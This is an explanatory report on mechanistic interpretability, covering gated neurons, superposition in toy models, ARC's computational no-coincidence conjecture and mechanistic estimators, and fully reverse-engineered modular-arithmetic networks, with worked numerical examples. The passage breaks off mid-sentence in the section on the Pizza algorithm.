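# Can a neural network be understood when its parts look random?

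## What the parts of a network are, and what it would mean to understand them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network takes in numbers that represent, for example, the words of a text or the pixels of an image. It multiplies and adds them through many successive layers to produce numbers that represent a prediction. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions or trillions of them.

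No one chooses these weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how researchers start from random values, have the model predict the next word of a text trillions of times, and use a separate algorithm to adjust the weights after each attempt so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual text, and nothing in the procedure favors weights that a person could interpret. For a language model, the loss on one word is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.30.

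Researchers can print out every weight in a network, record every intermediate value that a prompt produces, and still be unable to say how the model will respond to the next prompt. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the binary instructions, and the intermediate values, or activations, correspond to the contents of memory. The engineer has to work out which part of memory holds which variable, because the variable names are gone. The comparison is hopeful, since engineers do eventually understand very large programs. But a trained network, unlike a compiled program, had no author with variables in mind, and whether it contains anything like variables is an empirical question.

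### The layout of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the next steps in terms that many later papers have kept. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

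The layers alternate between two types, attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each has several attention heads working in parallel, and a head takes information from an earlier token's stream and adds it to a later token's stream. If a story introduces a character by name, attention heads can move the name to the point, many words later, where the model has to predict it. MLP layers contain the neurons and work on one token's stream at a time.

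A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers up to that point contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. All of these neurons have added their output to the same vector, so they cannot each have had a dimension to themselves.

There is no particular reason to expect individual entries of the residual stream to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Neurons are different. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would change what the model computes. Olah takes this as a reason to expect meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons, much as a processor that operates on bytes encourages programmers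 to store one thing per byte. This is a reason to look at neurons first, but it does not guarantee that they will be readable.

### One neuron, in numbers

In older networks, a neuron computes one weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Most recent language models use a gated neuron, which computes two sums and multiplies them. Shazeer (2020) introduced the version that became standard, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families among its adopters. With the number of weights held constant, SwiGLU reduced the loss on unseen text from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

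The formula for one gated neuron is short:

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

Here x is the residual stream at the current token, after a rescaling step. "Gate" and "up" are two lists of weights that belong to the neuron, and the dot means: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products. SiLU, which some authors call Swish, is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, brings large negative numbers almost to zero, and dips slightly below zero in between, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The neuron then adds

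activation × out

to the residual stream, where "out" is a third list of weights. Training fixes this output vector once and for all. Whatever the text, the neuron can only add more or less of the same vector, or subtract it.

Suppose that on some token the gate sum is 2 and the up sum is −1.5. SiLU(2) is 2 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 1.76, and 1.76 × −1.5 = −2.64, so the neuron subtracts 2.64 copies of its output vector. If the up sum were +1.5, the neuron would add 2.64 copies instead. If the output vector favours the word "again" as the next token, the neuron promotes "again" in one context and suppresses it in another. A gated neuron thus has a positive and a negative side, which recent authors call its poles, and a description of one side can be quite wrong about the other.

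| Gate sum | Up sum | SiLU of gate sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.27 | 0.40 |

The last two rows look negligible but sometimes matter. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the direction for "again". Its gate and up weights resemble each other, so they expected the two sums to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. Instead, on about 20 million tokens of text, 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate sum and a negative up sum. They found no obvious pattern in the text for two of the four sign combinations. The clear pattern appeared when both sums were negative, about 17% of the time. In those cases "again" was often the correct next word, or at least a plausible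 one, as after "once". A tool that recorded only the neuron's largest activations would have missed this. This is a single neuron, picked as a demonstration, but it shows that a unit can look senseless because of which activations the observer examined.

### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The network often represents a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a particular combination of activations from one neuron or many. The strength of that combination in the activation vector indicates how strongly the property is present.

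Olah concedes that a satisfying definition of "feature" is surprisingly hard to find. If a feature has to be a property that people can put into words, the definition excludes anything the network represents that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", although only "car" seems to correspond to something in the world. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, which assumes that it does decompose.

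A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. Its boundaries are unsettled. The pseudonymous writer CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, tried to work out how circuits might compete during training and found that the predictions depended heavily on how a circuit is defined.

The basic experiment on any of these units is ablation. The researcher sets a unit's activation to zero or another fixed value, runs the network again, and compares the output or the loss with the original. If the loss barely changes, the network apparently did not rely on that unit for that text.

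### Two ways of looking random

People who say that the inside of a network looks random may mean that single units mix unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older and more famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes this hypothesis and argues that most of the apparent mixtures are families of related meanings.

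"Random" also has a mathematical sense, in which a string of digits is random if no program shorter than the string can print it. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a few lines of code can produce them, so they are not random in this sense. The digits from a million rolls of a fair die almost certainly have no such short description. The worry about neural networks is that some of what they compute may be like the die rolls, made up of many particular adjustments that happen to lower the loss and have no description shorter than the computation itself.

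The two senses are independent. "Citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean" is an arbitrary mixture, but it is also a short description, and a usable one if accurate. And every neuron in a network might fit a one-word label while the network's answers depended on how hundreds of thousands of these neurons weigh against one another, in a way nobody could state briefly. Evidence that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures therefore does not reduce the second worry.

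### The gears and the machine

The rest of this report is organised around two questions. Can we give short, true descriptions of a network's parts, whether those are neurons or some better-chosen units? If so, do those descriptions together explain what the whole model does? Writers on the subject sometimes call these the question of the gears and the question of the machine. The phrase "gears-level model", common on the internet forums where many of these researchers write, refers to any model that describes a system's internal structure rather than only matching its inputs with its outputs. Having such a model is weaker than a yes to either question, since a gears-level model of a clock can be wrong about half of the wheels.

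Much of the disagreement of late 2026 is easier to follow if understanding a network's individual parts is kept separate from understanding the whole network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, lists three ways in which neurons could have proved intractable, all of which concern the parts. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role; they might respond to inputs too varied for any short description; or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron fires. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), praised the work and then compared it with the aims for understanding whole networks that Elhage and colleagues had stated in 2021: to explain safety problems, to identify new ones, and perhaps to anticipate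 those of models that do not exist yet.

### What an explanation has to do

To explain a part of a network, one must at least describe what it does. For a neuron, this includes both what makes it fire and what it then adds to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, complain that researchers have paid little attention to how the two fit together. Whether a neuron looks random can depend on which of the two is described. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does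 not mention the name. Its activation is negative in these cases, so it contributes the name by subtracting its output vector.

A good explanation also lets us predict behaviour that wasn't used to develop it. For a neuron, this means predicting whether it will fire on a new passage, and how strongly. For a whole model, it means predicting how the model will respond to a kind of prompt nobody has tried, which is far harder and is what people worried about safety mostly want.

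Researchers also test explanations by intervening on the network, because a neuron may fire reliably on some topic without the network using it, and prediction alone will not reveal this. If a neuron supplies the word "again", then ablating it should make "again" less likely in the right places and change little else. Researchers call an explanation faithful when tests of this kind show that it matches what the network computes, rather than merely sounding plausible. Quanta Magazine reports cases of self-repair, in which other components took over the work of a part that researchers had switched off, so an ablation that has no effect does not prove that the part was idle. Researchers have also found strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, and then altered its knowledge of that concept by editing a different place.

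An explanation of a network should be shorter than the network's weights. Olah starts from the impossibility of understanding a network as a table of inputs and outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^47 different texts of only ten tokens, so no one could read the table. An explanation has to do more than be shorter than that table, because the weights are already a finite and far shorter description of the same function. Olah does not expect the explanation to be brief, and thinks the work should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. A true explanation of a large model might fill a library and still be much shorter than the weights.

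Coverage of the whole model is the most demanding standard, and researchers have often had to set it aside. Elhage and colleagues got their clear results from toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness. For years afterwards, the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was still to understand a network fully by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact to produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. The update's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in deployed models and the growing share of these models' reasoning that they do not put into words. Because the team had such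 practical reasons to change its priorities, the change is weak evidence about whether full coverage is possible.

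## Theory: why neurons can look random when the concepts are not

A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that gave each feature its own perpendicular direction could represent no more than 1,000 features there. Text has far more than 1,000 properties that help to predict the next word. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular, and the number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

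Features that share space interfere with one another. When one feature is active, its vector points slightly along the directions of others, so those look slightly active too. If many features are active at once, the false signals add up and obscure the real ones. Interference is less of a problem when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all inputs, because few are then active together. Much of what a language model knows is sparse in this sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives its own authors as an example, since models know of several of them even though their names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for sharing space, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)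 points out.

In 1986 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky was already treating concepts as patterns of activity over many units. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition in artificial networks to Arora and colleagues, whose work on word vectors suggested that the vector of an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate meanings. Their new contribution, in 2022, was to train small networks on features they had made up, so that they could check whether training produced superposition.

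### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n numbers, and each number stands for one feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives how far h points along each feature's direction. The biases b are constants that training also adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by an importance the experimenters choose.

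Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. Storing an extra feature adds at least as much error through interference as it removes, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that a ReLU network with 20 features and 5 dimensions did the same when the features were dense. As they made the features sparser, the network began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and later in more elaborate arrangements. The less important features went into superposition first. The ReLU makes superposition useful by removing negative false signals, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive ones as well.

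### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, every entry of WᵀW is the cosine of the angle between two directions: 1 for a feature with itself, 0.309 for neighbours, and −0.809 for features 144° apart. Setting each bias to −0.309 exactly cancels the false signal between neighbours.

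The features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and an active feature has the value 1. If only feature 1 is active, its output is 1 − 0.309, or about 0.69. Its two neighbours each get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. The two features on the far side each get −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network therefore recovers the active feature at reduced strength and produces no false signals.

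The network fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. They lie 144° apart, so each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, and the network outputs zero for both. Feature 2 is absent from the input but lies between them, so the network wrongly outputs 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309, or 0.31, for it.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
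| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained networks rescale their vectors to make up for the lost strength. By the same arithmetic, vectors of length 1.20 with biases of −0.447 would restore a lone feature to 1.00, but would also raise the phantom in the last row to 0.45.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often clashing features are active together. Suppose each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then exactly one feature is active on about 20% of inputs, and a clashing pair is active with no other features on about 1%. If each feature is instead active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs, and the network does better to represent two features properly and ignore the other three.

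The switch between these strategies is abrupt. Given two features and one dimension, a network can represent either feature alone, or represent both in opposite directions and fail on inputs that contain both. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each option and found that the best choice changes suddenly as sparsity and importance vary. Their trained networks switched at about the same points. They found this somewhat encouraging because it suggests that every model may have a regime with no superposition, though the model would probably perform much worse there. Features in their larger toy networks also repeatedly formed pentagons, triangles and tetrahedra, but the researchers thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly a quirk of the set-up.

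### What an observer of neurons would see

If feature 1 in the pentagon points along the axis of the first of the two hidden numbers, that number is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Someone who recorded only this number would see it respond to all five features and might well call it random, even though the features themselves are clean.

The hidden numbers in the pentagon are not strictly neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. So Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, and features then lined up with neurons. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were dense, but neurons came to represent several features each as sparsity rose. Some networks had both kinds of neuron.

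Another network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it would cover only 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron appears to respond to a single feature if you look only at its strongest activations, but its weaker activations reveal a mix of features. Researchers had reported the same pattern in language models.

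If superposition is the cause, features that share a neuron need not be related in meaning, because the loss does not depend on meaning, so the grouping looks nearly arbitrary to an observer. But Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence it. The toy networks used perpendicular directions for features that tend to occur together, where there was room, and let features that never occur together interfere. The neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean fits this pattern fairly well, since few passages contain two of the four. On this account, it is a mistake to look for a theme that unites them, whereas Cammarata's rival account holds that most mixtures do have one.

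If this theory is right, neurons are the wrong unit of description, and labelling them more carefully would not help much. It would be better to look for the directions, which researchers have tried to recover with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

### From toy networks to real ones

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen in a trained network, but not that it explains the mixed neurons of any particular language model. They said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They argue that their toy networks are relevant because they reproduce observations from real ones. The observations listed in *Toy Models of Superposition* include the existence of polysemantic neurons and their appearance in the same layers as clean ones.

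The resemblance is real, but it does not prove that a language model lacks room for its features, because mixed neurons can have other causes. Lecomte and colleagues showed that they can arise incidentally in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes this to noise in the neurons or to training penalties that favour sparse activity, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes the result as a complement to the theory based on a shortage of room. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, as experimenters do for a toy network.

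*Spectral Superposition* also distinguishes storing features in superposition, which takes few resources, from computing with them, which provably takes more. The number of nearly perpendicular directions is therefore a poor guide to how many features a layer can compute with.

Even with a complete list of features, the whole model would still be hard to understand. Interference also affects the connections between features, so some of the weights linking them may be by-products of overlap that serve no useful function. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central issue for moving from explaining one response to explaining the model in general.

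### Must a surprising behaviour have a reason?

Superposition is an optimistic theory because it posits clean features beneath neurons that look random. But a network might also do something striking that has no explanation shorter than the network itself. Whether that can happen is partly a mathematical question, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal answer, which is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

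Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The center, or ARC, researches the theory of making AI systems safe. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that turn strings of bits into other strings and never give the same output for two different inputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit on strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that C never turns a string ending in n zeros into a string ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes C and a further string π, called the advice, and meets two conditions:

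- Whenever P(C) holds, V(C, π) = 1 for some π of length polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. In plain words, every circuit with this very unlikely property has a reasonably short hint that lets a fast checker accept it, and almost no ordinary circuit has such a hint.

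The property is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. With n = 10, about a million strings end in ten zeros, and a circuit that shuffled strings at random would send each of them to another such string with probability 1/1,024. On average, this would happen to 1,024 of them, and the chance that it would happen to none is about e^(−1024), or roughly one in 10^445. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

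If the figure in the conjecture were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever short, checkable proofs exist for the presence of a solution, they also exist for its absence. Most complexity theorists think that claim is false. The remaining 1% allows for explanations that make a property plausible without proving it. Neyman's example is a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Such a circuit has the property with a probability of about 37%, and there may be no further explanation for why a particular one has it. The checker therefore has to accept a description of this design as an explanation, even though the description is equally true of circuits that lack the property.

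A proof of the conjecture would give interpretability researchers limited reassurance, because the hint need not be readable or describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense, and the conjecture gives no method for finding it. For ARC, the surprising property is that a trained network reaches a far lower loss than a random one. ARC wants an explanation of this that an algorithm can use, even if people can't follow it. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable even in this sense.

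*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks, without taking a side on whether it is true. Dunbar and Aaronson needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a striking pattern in the outputs might not be a coincidence. They showed that very wide networks behave this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU does not meet this condition, and its outputs on different inputs grow more alike with depth, but ReLU minus 0.40 does meet it. The unlikely property in their version is that no input from a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. They would treat a disproof of the conjecture as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common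 and that we should expect to find them inside AI models.

The conjecture appears to still be open in early December 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, proved that a weak form implies much stronger ones, given a plausible extra assumption, but it did not settle whether the weak form is true. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck.

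### Predicting a random network without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since worked mostly on a related but more practical idea, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. The principle, which Neyman set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025), holds that some "mechanistic" method can always do at least as well in the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network that is no longer than roughly the network itself. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the rough idea is to deduce the average from the weights without ever assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network returns 1 on each of a hundred random inputs, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average other than 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic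 estimator would count the hundred known cases and leave its estimate for all the others at 0.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works forward one layer at a time. At each layer it tracks the means of the activations, how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far their distribution is from a normal one. The mean at the last layer is the estimate of the network's expected output. To reach a mean squared error of about ε² on a network n neurons wide, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², while the paper's best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and it applies when the permitted error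 is small.

They checked the method on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With the same amount of computation, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million to within 30%, whereas that many samples would usually contain no such event.

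A network with random weights has no concepts to find and no neurons worth labelling. We can still predict its average behaviour from its weights, because "these weights are random" is a short and very informative description. But this does not explain why the network responds as it does to a particular input.

ARC also made a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that this holds for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. They also reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the general claim. The disproof does not refute the matching sampling principle or the no-coincidence conjecture.

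Trained networks are still hard to analyze because training selects weights for their effects, so the weights are no longer random. Wu and colleagues suggest treating them as a structured part plus a random part, but leave open how to find the structure. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from the code than what the program does. Michael Winer, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), accepts that weights scrambled this way would defeat any analysis of the finished network. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Winer concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning such structure into usable advice.

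## Small networks whose whole mechanism has been worked out

Trained weights are hard to analyze in general, but researchers have recovered a nearly complete algorithm from a few small networks. In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out how a network performs modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

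### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The network had four attention heads, an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons and about 227,000 weights in all. Its input was two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network memorised the training pairs early, but it kept failing on the test pairs until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

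Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol with its own vector of 128 entries. If you read off one entry for all 113 numbers, you get a list of values with no visible order. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to rewrite these lists as sums of waves. A list without structure would need all 56 possible frequencies, but here only six had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency 42 completes 42 cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113.

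Such a wave is hard to recognise without the transform. A cosine of frequency 42 takes its seven highest values at inputs 0, 35, 78, 43, 70, 8 and 105, so a list of the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron tuned to this wave would look random.

Each wave places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

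cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers produce approximations of these two quantities. The output weights then combine them with the cosine and sine of each candidate answer c to give a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the correct remainder.

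### The same calculation with modulus 5

With modulus 5 and frequency 1, the numbers 0 to 4 are 72° apart on the circle. If a = 3 and b = 4, then a is at 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and b is at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle of the number 2. The score for each candidate c is cos(2π(7 − c)/5), which is largest at c = 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

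| Candidate c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but the second widens the margin. With modulus 113 the extra frequencies matter much more, because on a single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998. A wrong answer that scores high on one frequency usually scores low on another, so adding the scores separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

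### How the account was tested

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used the algorithm, since the waves in its weights might have been an unused by-product of training. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five.

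They ran a similar test on the MLP layer. If the network uses the algorithm, its output should depend on only ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them instead raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing among 113 answers would give.

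Most individual neurons, like the network as a whole, had short descriptions that held up when tested by intervention. A formula using a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Knowing the mechanism also let them track how the circuit developed, which the test scores had not shown. They removed the five frequencies from versions of the network saved during training and measured how much the loss on the training pairs rose. The circuit had formed gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while performance on the test pairs stayed flat. Test performance improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards smaller values, and the network never generalised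 without this or some similar pressure.

A more favourable case would be hard to design. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what function the network computed, a single circuit performed the whole computation, and mathematicians routinely represent modular addition as rotation. The analysis still took a great deal of manual effort.

### When the usual transform shows only noise

Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed at first to use a messier algorithm, because earlier researchers had found that their weights were spread over all frequencies. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the set-up of Nanda and colleagues with multiplication modulo 113 and found the same spread using the ordinary Fourier transform. None of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy at a single frequency.

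Nguyen then relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which 3 must be raised to give that number modulo 113. Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so the relabelling turns multiplication into addition. For example, modulo 5, the number 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵. Powers of 2 repeat every four steps modulo 5, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, or 2, which matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Under Nguyen's new labels, 496 of the 512 neurons passed the same test, and the embedding had only four important frequencies.

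This is perhaps the clearest recent case of a network looking disordered because of how it was observed. Nguyen found the mechanism in about 80% of networks started from different random weights, though the evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations like those for addition. The right labels came from number theory, which Nguyen knew to try because the task was multiplication. For a neuron in the middle of a language model, there is usually no comparable theory. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extended Nguyen's method to moduli for which division by some nonzero numbers is impossible, and explained a substantial fraction, but not all, of the network's representations and scores.

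### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much the attention layer could adapt to its input. With ordinary attention, they found the algorithm described above, which they called the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that both numbers always got equal weight, they found a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

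The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which lies somewhere inside it, and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Its scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With modulus 5 and frequency 1, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 give 2. The Clock scores the correct answer at 1 for both sums. The Pizza scores it at 0.81 for 3 and 4, which are neighbours on the circle, but at only 0.31 for 0 and 2, whose midpoint is closer to the centre. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is nearly at the centre and the slice is hard to identify, so the network needs several circles so that pairs that are nearly opposite on one can be distinguished on another.

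The extra factor gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The predominant algorithm changed abruptly as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Although all the networks had learned the same simple sum, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles by the study's strict test. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for future study.

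Neither account explained how the MLP layer did its share. Nanda and colleagues had established what went into it and what came out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out the intermediate step for Pizza networks. Each neuron there responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, a shift along the wave, and the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

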